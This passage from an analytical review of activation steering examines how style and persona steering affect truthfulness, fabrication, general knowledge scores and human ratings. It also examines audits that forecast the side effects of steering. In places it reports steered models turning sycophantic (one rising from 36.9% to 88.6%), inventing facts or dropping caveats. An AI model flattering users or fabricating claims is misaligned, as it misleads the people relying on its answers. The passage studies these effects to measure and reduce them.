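| StyliTruth | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

StyliTruth has the best combined score in both languages. In English, it scores 0.98 on style and 0.39 on truth, compared with 0.81 and 0.14 for ordinary contrastive steering. About six in ten of StyliTruth's English answers still fail the truth test.

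The combined score, S-TI, summarizes this failure poorly. The fluency score depends on how predictable the text is to the unedited model, so archaic English scores low however well written, and no method scores above 0.27 on fluency in English. This keeps OA low, and S-TI, as a harmonic mean, stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. If every StyliTruth answer in English were true and informative, its S-TI would rise only from 0.28 to 0.36.

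Similarity to the unedited model's answers again predicts errors poorly. DRESS's English answers average 0.82 on similarity, but only a third are true and informative. Vector prompt scores higher than CAA on similarity (0.74 versus 0.62) but gives fewer true and informative answers.

### How many answers the scores rest on

The test set probably had 72 questions, although a few figures in the paper don't fit that number. The paper doesn't give the size, but every truth score in the main results is a multiple of 1/72. For example, the ordinary vector's 0.1389 is 10/72, and StyliTruth's 0.3889 is 28/72. The style scores are multiples of 1/80, so the two kinds of score may come from different sets of answers.

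With 72 questions, the 95% confidence interval for StyliTruth's English truth score runs from about 28% to 50%, and the interval for CAA runs from 8% to 24%. The difference between the two methods is very unlikely to be due to chance. StyliTruth's lead over DRESS could be, because it is only four answers, 28 against 24.

Tests on three more models make StyliTruth's lead over DRESS more believable. StyliTruth gives more true and informative answers than DRESS in all eight combinations of model and language, though in one case the difference is a single answer. These results aren't independent, since they probably reuse the same questions. One row looks like a copying error, because the Chinese results for CAA on Qwen2 7B match those on the 14-billion-parameter model to four decimal places in every column.

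StyliTruth has another advantage over DRESS because it also steers towards truth, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA itself. Shen and colleagues rearranged the benchmark into 2,312 pairs of answers, several for each question, and don't say whether they kept the test questions out of the pairs that supplied the truth directions. But the extra data alone doesn't seem to account for the gain. When they steered for both in Chinese without separating style from truth, 23 of 72 answers were true and informative, compared with 22 for DRESS and 36 for the full method.

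### Whether truthfulness collapses

The main results omit the unsteered model, so they can't show how much truthfulness any method removes. For the Chinese task, a separate test that varies how many directions StyliTruth edits in each head provides a substitute baseline. With zero directions, the formula adds nothing to the activations, so the model should behave as if it were unedited. Its style score is close to zero, as expected, and 68% of its answers are true and informative.

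Compared with that control, the loss in Chinese is large. The count falls from 49 of 72 answers to 21 with CAA, 22 with DRESS and 7 with ITI. With StyliTruth it falls to 36, which is about half the loss with DRESS.

This score can fall without the model making more false claims. Several of the printed Chinese answers avoid the question or make no sense. ITI's answer to whether Apple computers get viruses amounts to "who cares?", and DRESS's answer to what the Emancipation Proclamation did is that it is a long story. Both should fail because they don't give the reader a correct answer, even though neither is a fabrication. "Collapse" therefore seems a fair word for the loss of usable answers in Chinese, but the study doesn't separate fabricated answers from evasive or nonsensical ones.

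The English evidence is weaker because there is no such control. LM-Steer changed the style of only 39% of the English answers, yet only 24% of its answers were true and informative, a lower share than with DRESS or StyliTruth. The unedited model may already do badly on the English questions, in which case styling causes much less of the failure than the word "collapse" suggests. Alternatively, LM-Steer may damage answers without making them Shakespearean. It can do damage, as its English truth scores of 0.04 on Qwen2 7B and 0.06 on Qwen2.5 7B show. Scores for the unedited model would show which explanation is right.

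### Archaic wording and the judge

GPT-4o judged whether answers were truthful and informative. Under the English prompts, it had to ignore style and reply yes or no on whether the answer was correct, then on whether it was helpful. These prompts didn't include TruthfulQA's reference answers, so GPT-4o had to rely on its own knowledge. Under the Chinese prompts, an answer only had to be correct "to some degree", so scores in the two languages are hard to compare.

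The English verdicts on truth and helpfulness also overlap heavily. The judge counted 25 of DRESS's answers as true, 28 as helpful and 24 as both. It evidently treated most false answers as unhelpful, so the helpfulness score adds little to the truth score.

The paper's main example of an untruthful answer may be true. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, the model steered with DRESS gave a reply with a garbled opening. The opening most likely means that nobody has ever documented such birds, and the full answer ends by saying that their skill "is not to be compared with" human precision. It also suggests that some birds might learn arithmetic in colleges. A reader who worked through the spelling would probably accept the main point, but a judge could easily miss the negation.

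Other printed examples are harder to mark with a single yes or no. DRESS's English answer about Apple computers ends with the correct conclusion that they can get viruses, but first gives an invented explanation that early models resisted viruses because they were made of a metal that nobody could work.

The answers also contain plain errors, including some by StyliTruth. Both ITI and DRESS named Sweden as the country with the most Nobel laureates, and DRESS gave a made-up total of 24 laureates. StyliTruth correctly named the United States. But when asked what medieval scholars thought about the shape of the Earth, it answered that they generally believed it was flat, which is the misconception the question tests for.

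Difficult wording can't explain all the differences between methods. Vector prompt, ITI and DRESS have nearly identical English style scores, from 0.98 to 0.99, but 6, 14 and 24 of their answers, respectively, pass the truth test. If Shakespearean English alone caused the failures, the three counts should be closer. However, some methods may produce more garbled Shakespearean English than others, and a style classifier might not detect the difference.

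Researchers could measure the judge's error rate by writing answers they know to be true or false in Shakespearean English and counting how often the judge mislabels them. They could also have someone translate the steered answers into modern English before the judge scores them. Shen and colleagues report neither check, so their truth scores mix the steered model's errors with the judge's.

### A vector for making things up

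Persona experiments can test fabrication more directly, because researchers can steer a model towards or away from making things up. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents an automated way to build a steering vector from a description of a trait. The system writes prompts that encourage or suppress the trait and uses the model's responses as the two contrasting sets of texts. Adding the resulting "hallucination" vector to a model made it invent information.

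Subtracting the vector should then make a model more truthful, and in one test it did. *Persona-Vector Routing* describes a system that uses the prompt's activations to estimate how likely Llama 3.1 8B is to hallucinate, and subtracts the vector only when the risk is high. With this system, the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 38.6% to 51.2%.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) found a serious drawback in a test on newly learned facts. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. They suspected this would make the model more likely to invent facts, because new true facts and invented ones are both unfamiliar to it. They then compared two remedies.

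The first remedy was ordinary steering against the hallucination vector while the model wrote. The second, preventative steering, added the hallucination vector during the extra training and removed it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. The weights still change in other ways, so this is a training method rather than activation steering in the usual sense.

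| Condition | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 6% |
| After the extra training, no steering | 93% |
| Steering against hallucination during generation, λ = 2 | 37% |
| Preventative steering during training, λ = 1.25 | 79% |

Both remedies brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100, but steering during generation also suppressed more than half of the true facts the model had learned. The vector seems to control something like how readily the model states unfamiliar things, whether or not they are true. A more hesitant model should score better on TruthfulQA because the questions invite confident mistakes, which may explain why the two tests give such different impressions.

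### What happens to general knowledge scores

Researchers often check for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Anthropic found that steering against bad traits after training reduced those traits but could lower MMLU scores, while preventative steering had little or no effect on scores. Chen and Arditi found the same pattern in their experiment with new facts.

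Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the comparison for hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On three models, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across preventative steering strengths for either trait. But preventative steering did much less to stop hallucination than in Chen and Arditi's experiment. After training on data full of hallucinations, all three models still expressed the trait at 70% or more at the highest steering strength. The difference may come from the harsher training data, or from steering only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

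Tang and colleagues also steered the original models against both traits during generation. Expression of each trait fell below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with the hallucination vector at λ = 3, which reduced it to 40%. They didn't measure MMLU for this kind of steering.

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model still writes well. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards and away from six personas, including humorous, passionate and hallucinating ones. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the models' written answers were incoherent. Choosing one of four options probably requires much less of a model's ability than writing a paragraph.

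This seems to conflict with Chen and Arditi's finding that steering during generation substantially lowers MMLU scores. The set-ups differ in ways that could matter. Izawa and colleagues steered one layer of the original models, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer of a model they had just retrained. A drop in MMLU is a warning sign, but a steered model that keeps its score may still make false statements.

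Coherence scores have a different weakness. The judge that Izawa and colleagues used counts both clarity and the absence of hallucinations as part of coherence, so a lower score could mean that the text is unclear, contains hallucinations, or both.

### Persona steering in school answers and simple facts

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) tested longer factual answers and included an unsteered control. Three models answered ten school exam prompts in science and English, each with a marking scheme and some with a source text. The researchers steered each model towards and away from seven traits, including humour, optimism and hallucination, at a strength of 2. GPT-5.2 marked 100 answers for each setting, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

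Steering lowered marks much more in Qwen3 4B than in Qwen3 32B. For Qwen3 4B, 13 of the 14 steered versions differed significantly from the unsteered model, and humour lowered the average mark most, by 0.42. For Qwen3 32B, none of the 14 differed significantly, and the largest drop was 0.06, from the hallucination vector. This doesn't prove that larger models are inherently safer to steer, because the same λ can steer one model more strongly than another.

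Steering harmed answers to factual science questions less than answers to open-ended English ones. In Qwen3 4B, steering towards a trait changed the average mark by 0.07 in science and 0.26 in English. In the 32B model, the changes were 0.010 and 0.105, a larger ratio of about 11 to 1, but that model showed no significant effects overall. An essay about a story requires the model to choose evidence and build an argument, which leaves more room for a persona than a question about how substances cross a cell membrane.

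In Qwen3 4B, steering toward any of the seven opposite traits also lowered the marks, and the "factual" direction was among the most harmful. General disruption explains this better than precise control of truthfulness. Wu and Henriksson describe fabricated evidence and self-contradictions among the failures but don't count them. The marks don't measure fabrication directly, because an answer could also lose marks when a joke replaces a required point.

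A small test of milder characters had a better result. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge to make models agree less readily with users. To check that the models hadn't just become contrary, they presented Qwen 3 32B with eight true claims and eight false ones, such as the claim that water is a chemical element. With each of these two vectors, the model gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With the Skeptic vector, it rejected the claim about water by saying "I must respectfully disagree", which changed the manner of its answer but not its accuracy.

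Even with all 16 answers correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 17%, and the claims seem easy for a model of this size. An AI grader checked only whether each answer contained the correct fact, so an answer that also included an invented detail would have passed. The Devil's Advocate vector left three of the 16 cases unresolved, and the Pacifist vector at a higher strength made the model repeat itself in loops instead of answering.

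## Human ratings of steered text

A classifier can give high scores to text that readers would reject. Konen and colleagues, who introduced style vectors of this kind in 2024, scored their outputs only with software, using a sentiment analyser for the restaurant-review vectors and a classifier for six emotions. With the older, separately trained vectors, the classifier seemed to show successful steering for four of the six emotions. When Konen and colleagues read the texts, they found that most of those at λ = 0.75 and above just repeated keywords such as "sadly". The vectors they built by averaging activations were much more stable, but Konen and colleagues left human studies for later.

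A team with several of the same members ran a human evaluation of activation steering in 2026. Diallo and colleagues call it the first, although at least two papers from 2025 had already reported human ratings.

### Six emotions at eight strengths

The study used an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B and steering vectors built from about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The 19 prompts included a request for a fairy tale and a comparison of coffee and tea. For each prompt, the model wrote one text for every combination of six target emotions and seven steering strengths (λ) from 0.05 to 0.35, plus an unsteered text at λ = 0.

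For each prompt, ten people read the texts in random order and rated each one from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. After dropping 37 people who rushed or failed a test of recognising emotions in writing, the researchers had 190 raters and more than 7,000 ratings. The table gives the average rating of the target emotion.

| Target emotion | λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.35 |
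|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

Surprise did not respond, and its rating went from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength.

Diallo and colleagues conclude that strengths around 0.15 reliably bring out the target emotion while the text stays comprehensible. They are clearly right about comprehensibility, which fell only from 5.91 to 5.66 for anger, from 5.83 to 5.70 for disgust and from 5.79 to 5.69 for fear between λ = 0 and 0.15.

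But at a λ of 0.15, the emotion was often faint. Texts steered towards anger got the same average rating for joy as for anger, and raters scored texts steered towards disgust slightly higher for sadness (2.17) than for disgust (1.98). Plainly disgusted text required a λ of about 0.25, where comprehensibility fell to 4.66. At 0.35 it fell to 2.77, so the most disgusted texts were also hard to follow. Texts steered towards joy or sadness lost little comprehensibility even at the highest λ.

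### What the effect sizes measure

The paper summarises its results with partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation left unexplained:

η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. The result ranges from 0 (the factor makes no difference) to 1 (the factor leaves no variation unexplained). The paper's abstract highlights 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise. Disgust ratings differ partly because the texts had different target emotions, and partly because raters reacted inconsistently to those differences. The value of 0.616 means the target emotion accounts for about 62% of the combined variation from these two sources.

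These figures average over all steering strengths, so they don't measure the effect of increasing the strength, λ. Joy's figure, 0.618, is also larger than disgust's. The interaction between emotion and strength is a better guide. For disgust, it measures whether disgust ratings change with λ differently when disgust is the target than when another emotion is. The interaction is 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear, 0.125 for joy, 0.117 for anger, 0.098 for sadness and 0.013 for surprise. Disgust and fear still have the largest effects, but these are much smaller than the abstract suggests. The effect of λ on comprehensibility was 0.488.

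The evidence is also narrower than it looks from the number of raters. The average for each combination of emotion and strength covers 19 texts, one per prompt, so it could change with a new set of prompts.

### Agreement between people and the classifier

According to the abstract of Diallo and colleagues' paper, human and automatic ratings of quality agree strongly (mean correlation 0.776, range 0.157 to 0.985). In the body of the paper, however, the calculation uses ratings of emotional intensity. For each emotion, they averaged the human ratings and the classifier scores at each of the eight steering strengths, then correlated the two sets of eight averages.

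| Emotion | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 0.971 |
| Joy | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 0.157 |

The value for surprise may be low because steering hardly changed the surprise in the texts, and not because the classifier is bad at recognising it. Both sets of averages were nearly flat, which left little variation to compare. Without surprise, the mean is 0.90. An automatic score that tracks human ratings well for one style may be untested for another, and a single average across styles can hide this.

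The high correlations also need careful interpretation, because any two measures that rise with λ will correlate strongly over eight averages, even if they differ on many individual texts. They can also differ on the size of the change. When the researchers steered for anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose above 0.5. People saw more disgust in those texts too, but they also saw a clear rise in anger. People rated each emotion on its own scale, whereas the classifier divides a fixed total probability among the emotions, so a large rise in disgust leaves less room for anger to rise.

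For comprehensibility, the paper compares only the shapes of the human and automatic rating curves. The automatic score came from the same model that wrote the texts, and it began to fall at about the same λ as the human ratings. This supports using the automatic score to find the λ at which the text starts to become harder to understand.

Raters were not very consistent with one another. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, a single person's ratings scored 0.24 to 0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering, while the average of ten people's ratings scored 0.71 to 0.87. Repeating the study with only one or two raters per text would give much noisier results.

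### Readable texts with different events

The comprehensibility question doesn't measure whether steering preserved the content, and the printed examples suggest that it often didn't. One prompt asks about a typical day for a family in the 1980s. In the unsteered version, the father has an office job, the mother buys fresh food and everyone watches television comedies after a spaghetti dinner. With λ = 0.2 for anger, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford others, and the mother has no washing machine. With λ = 0.35 for sadness, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay and the children feel unloved. All three versions are easy to read, but the steered ones change the family's income as well as the tone.

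Konen and colleagues had used almost the same prompt two years earlier. Their positive vector, built from restaurant reviews, produced a description of a day organised around a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. They recognised that the training texts had biased the vector towards food. A rater asked about positivity and clarity would have had no reason to mark the text down for this bias.

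None of these details is strictly a fabrication, because the family is imaginary. Most of the 19 prompts in the newer study are similarly open-ended, and the clearest exception is a request to summarise the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. If the same vectors made the same kinds of change to a report about a real family, the claim of poverty would be false, and raters who saw only the report could not know that.

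Human ratings also missed a side effect of steering in an earlier study. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards or away from a warm, friendship-seeking manner and asked 297 people to rate conversations with it. Perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, while ratings of coherence, clarity and grammar showed no significant trend. But in separate automated tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The raters weren't wrong about coherence, but none of their scales measured sycophancy.

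### Choosing between two rewrites

Tran and colleagues showed raters a Reddit post and two rewrites of it, one from the steered Qwen3 4B model and one from TinyStyler, the small model trained to imitate authors. Three people judged each of 70 pairs. They chose the steered rewrite 114 times and TinyStyler's 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the steered rewrite 61.6% of the time (95% confidence interval, 53% to 70%). GPT-4.1 preferred it more often, in 71.2% of its non-tied comparisons.

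The two percentages measure somewhat different things. Survey participants chose which rewrite better matched a sample of the target author's writing, then saw the original post and chose which rewrite better preserved its meaning. Tran and colleagues report only one tally, without saying whether it covers style, meaning, or both. They told GPT-4.1 to judge style alone. Participants also saw only the 70 shortest items, to limit their reading, whereas GPT-4.1 judged the full Reddit set. So we can't tell from the gap of about ten points whether GPT-4.1 rates steering too highly.

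One pair of rewrites from the survey, printed in the paper, shows how votes can miss errors. The source text's point is that a footballer can be valuable even if top clubs won't sign him. Its example is Robben, whom Barcelona and Real Madrid also wouldn't buy, though he is better than Rooney ("Wazza"). One rewrite keeps the clubs and the example but breaks off in the middle of its last word. The other drops Robben and both clubs. In it, a player can be valuable "Especially if he is better than Wazza", which turns a statement about Robben into a condition. A vote for either rewrite records neither fault. Raters could also answer "neither", but the published tally doesn't count those answers separately.

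In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), five of the researchers compared pairs of texts, making 200 choices each about which text expressed the emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. They did not rate meaning. Their choices broadly followed GPT-4o's scores, but with smaller margins between methods. The five agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59).

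### A rating task that would catch changed facts

A better task would have the model restyle source texts with checkable details, such as notices or news reports, each at several steering strengths, including λ = 0.

1. One group reads only the outputs. They rate the style and comprehensibility, then answer questions about the main facts of the source.
2. A second group sees each output beside its source. They go through the output sentence by sentence and mark every claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. Where a claim has changed, they say whether the requested style called for it.
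3. Both groups also receive faithful restylings written by people, some with planted errors, so that the researchers can measure how many errors raters miss in each style.

The questions would reveal omissions, such as a clinic notice that leaves out "at noon", and the comparison with the source would reveal additions, such as a mention of the nurses' flu.

Researchers have tried most of these parts separately. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, had people answer comprehension questions from simplified texts. At least 14% of the questions were unanswerable, even with texts from the best of the trained systems. For the second step, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) offers usable instructions. Annotators read the whole source first, ignore style and outside knowledge, and reject a sentence that invents a fact, presents an opinion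 as a fact or omits something in a way that distorts the meaning. A steering study would have to drop the requirement that sentences be neutral, since a steered text is supposed to have a tone.

Rating whole texts would be quicker but less reliable. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's overall verdicts on benchmark summaries with sentence-level verdicts from five LLM judges. Under the benchmarks' rule, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. People's verdicts matched the average of the sentence-level verdicts more closely than they matched this rule, and a manual review found errors in a substantial share of the summaries people had passed. An overall rating would therefore tend to pass a steered text with one invented detail among ten accurate sentences.

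The planted errors matter because style can affect how carefully people check. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers' error reports with the researchers' own and found that crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. If steering makes a model sound more assertive, raters could report fewer fabrications even when the true number has risen.

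The task would also need many more texts than the emotion study had. Suppose that 5% of unsteered rewrites contain a fabrication and steering raises this to 10%. Researchers would need roughly 430 independent texts at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 19 texts, they would expect fabrications in about one text without steering and two with it.

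## Audits of what else changes when style is steered

Researchers can only find the side effects they think to measure, which is why Kirk and colleagues' human raters missed a rise in sycophancy. In a wide audit, researchers steer one property at a time and score the output on dozens of others, which makes them less likely to miss a side effect. But a single judge model usually has to apply many short scoring guides to each answer, and few of those guides involve checking facts.

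### One slope for every pair of behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, audited 67 behaviours, including humour, empathy, thoroughness and the writing of software tests, in three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B). For each behaviour, they built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts that encourage or suppress it. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The other behaviours stayed in the audit as possible side effects.

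Each steered model answered 96 prompts, including vague requests, coding problems, questions about a document and messages from angry customers. For every vector and prompt, it wrote four answers at each of five steering strengths (λ), from negative to positive, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. Ong and colleagues chose the widest range of λ that kept the text free of degeneration, so degeneration can't explain the side effects. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

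To measure how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, they fit a straight line to the scores s for each prompt. Its slope is

β = Σ (λ − λ̄) s / Σ (λ − λ̄)²

where λ̄ is the average strength. The average slope over all the prompts fills one cell of a table that they call the cross-effect matrix. Each row of the matrix is a steered behaviour and each column a measured one. Multiplying a slope by the width of the vector's range of λ gives the total change in score.

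Suppose a vector for humour runs from λ = −0.02 to 0.02, and the average scores for admitting uncertainty at the five strengths are 2.4, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 2.0. The slope is −0.012 / 0.001 = −12, so the score changes by −12 × 0.04 = −0.48, or about half a point, across the full range. Compared with the unsteered model, the funniest setting lowers the score by only about half that much.

A straight-line fit can miss harm that occurs in both steering directions. When Braun and colleagues steered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for sentiment, contradictions more than doubled in both directions, so a line through the counts would be almost flat. Ong and colleagues tested for curves and found real but small ones in the behaviours they scored. They did not score fabrication, which may not follow a straight line.

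### How common the side effects are

After correction for testing thousands of pairs, steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of the tested pairs on Gemma 3 4B, 49% on Gemma 3 12B and 50% on Qwen, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of λ, and the largest exceeded one point. The true share of affected pairs may be higher, because the audit could rarely detect effects much below 0.1 points.

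As a control, the researchers steered in random directions. This changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects don't come from just disturbing the activations. But the control covered only six cells of the matrix, and a random direction probably has little to do with anything the model represents. A vector built from the same prompts with shuffled labels would have been a harder test because it would have more in common with the real vectors.

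The pattern of effects was also similar when Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from separate halves of the prompts, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between the halves. The judge's scores are less well supported. A second LLM judge agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the study's threshold for only four: empathy, the use of analogies, simple language for beginners and the detection of harmful intent.

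### Saying more or saying less

One dimension accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It runs from elaborate answers, with examples, background and unrequested suggestions, to short, punchy ones that cover only what the user asked. Many vectors with quite different purposes move the model along this dimension.

The pattern doesn't seem to arise simply because the judge rewarded long answers. Answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. The pattern also accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance in scores for unsteered answers, so it doesn't just reflect overlap between the scoring guides.

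A model that elaborates makes more claims, so it can produce more fabrications even if each claim is as reliable as before.

But in 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change came from something other than elaboration. Controlling the length of answers would therefore leave many side effects in place.

### Style and signs of caution

The listed behaviour closest to concision is "minimal-answer tendency", which means answering only what the user asked. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards it lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 and the score for initiative by 0.90, two of the largest effects in the matrix. These changes are unsurprising, and a user who wants short answers may welcome them. Steering towards analogies raised the score for simple, beginner-friendly language by 0.89, which also seems harmless.

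The effects on caution are more important. Steering the same model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often. Since the effect is a slope over steering strength, steering away from thoroughness should make the model disclose uncertainty less often. A reader of the shorter answer might then mistake a guess for an established fact, even if the model has invented nothing. Minimal answers carry a similar risk because, according to the scoring guide, they leave out caveats.

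None of the 67 scores measures whether an answer is true. "Uncertainty disclosure" rewards a model for expressing doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified. "Citation explicitness" rewards naming a source, so an invented source could presumably score well. The score closest to faithfulness measures whether the model uses only information in a supplied document. It could detect some invented claims, but it would also penalise true background knowledge, and only one of the six sets of prompts was designed around supplied documents.

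### Concise replies that seem less expert

Ong and colleagues cite an example of a style side effect from *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Cho and colleagues induced the styles by prompting rather than activation steering. They found 12 common style words in 127 papers on conversational agents, then gave three models instructions such as "Please be concise in your response." The models replied to the opening messages of 200 conversations, half everyday chat and half requests to a chatbot.

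Qwen3 8B judged whether a reply written with a style instruction or one written without it showed a given quality more strongly. If the instruction had no effect on that quality, the styled reply should win about 50% of the time. Concise replies won 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness.

These figures measure how expert a reply seems to a small judge model, which was not checking for errors. A concise reply could contain the same correct answer with less explanation. Still, the result fits the cross-effect matrix, in which shorter answers lose several other qualities.

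Cho and colleagues tested activation steering in this study only as a possible fix. On Llama 3 8B, they kept the instruction to be concise and added a steering vector for expertise. The table gives win rates against neutral replies on the test set.

| Method | Concise | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for concision | 81% | 28% |
| Prompt for concision and expertise | 48% | 71% |
| Prompt for concision, steer for expertise | 37% | 66% |

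The vector made the replies seem expert again, but the judge then rated them less concise than neutral ones. Prompting for both qualities worked slightly better on each measure. Other pairs conflicted less. For example, both scores rose when the researchers prompted for curiosity and steered for empathy.

### Why similar vectors don't have matching side effects

Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing steering vectors, is limited as a way to predict side effects because it is symmetric. If the vectors for humour and overconfidence pointed in nearly the same direction, a developer relying on it would expect a funnier model to be more overconfident, and a more overconfident model to be funnier. The measure cannot distinguish this from a case where only one of those effects occurs.

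The real effects of two traits on each other can differ. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects in both directions, Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26%, depending on the model. Cho and colleagues saw something similar with prompts. Replies from a model told to be expert seemed more efficient, winning 66% of comparisons, but replies from a model told to be efficient won fewer than 40% of comparisons on expertise.

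Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours that Ong and colleagues held out for testing. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, so a developer would need to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues therefore developed a forecast that treats the steered and measured behaviours differently. It uses only ordinary, unsteered answers.

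1. They collect between 1,288 and 2,039 answers from a model and have the judge score them. They also record activations at the layer where they would add a steering vector and at another layer four or five steps later.
2. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe r_j, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at the later layer.
3. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. It estimates what a push at the first layer will have become by the second.
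4. For a steering vector v_i, they calculate the forecast (W v_i) · r_j. A positive number predicts an increase in behaviour j, and a negative number predicts a decrease.

An example with two-number activations shows how the signs can differ. Let the vector for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty be (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6 in either order. Suppose W leaves the first number unchanged and doubles the second. The vectors become (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6) at the later layer.

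If the steering vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the probe for uncertainty is (0.5, 0.2), the forecast effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5, an increase. If the steering vector for uncertainty is (0.6, 1.6) and the probe for thoroughness is (0.4, −0.5), the forecast effect of steering uncertainty on thoroughness is 0.6 × 0.4 − 1.6 × 0.5 = −0.56, a decrease. The signs can differ because each calculation combines one behaviour's vector with the other's probe.

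The researchers tested the forecast on the tenth of side effects that it predicted would be largest. The forecast gave the correct direction for 68% of them on Gemma 3 4B, 78% on Gemma 3 12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is much less clear. Cosine's largest predictions were right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error. Cosine can do this well despite its limitation because most pairs with effects in both directions have matching signs. The forecast leads more clearly in ranking all the side effects of a new vector. Its rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine, though both are far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements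 would allow.

The forecast is also poor at finding the largest effects. A list of behaviours that shift under almost any steering identifies them better, but compiling that list requires steering experiments. A developer could use an existing list to decide what to test and the forecast to guess which way each behaviour will move.

In principle, the method could cover fabrication, because a behaviour needs only a probe, not its own steering vector. Training the probe would require answers in which invented claims are reliably labelled, which takes much more work than collecting a judge's impression of tone.

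### Separating the wrong amount from the wrong change

A model asked to make a text slightly more formal can make it far too formal, or it can change another property of the text. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate these errors by treating a text as a point in a space whose axes are formality, reading difficulty, length and variety of vocabulary, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate all four by formula, without a judge.

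Let z₀ be the source text's position, z* the requested position and ẑ the position of the output. The error z* − ẑ has one part along the line from z₀ to z* and another at right angles to it. The measures are

miscalibration = |error along the requested direction| / |z* − z₀|

off-target movement = |error at right angles to it| / |ẑ − z₀|

The second measure, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the size of the unrequested change relative to the total distance the text moved.

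Suppose a notice scores 0.3 for formality and 0.4 for reading difficulty. A user wants to raise its formality to 0.7 without changing its difficulty, but the rewrite scores 0.6 for formality and 0.8 for difficulty. The requested move was (0.4, 0), the actual move was (0.3, 0.4), and the error is (0.1, −0.4). Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the rewrite fell a quarter short of the requested increase in formality. The text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so off-target movement is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The rewrite would look fairly successful if only formality were measured.

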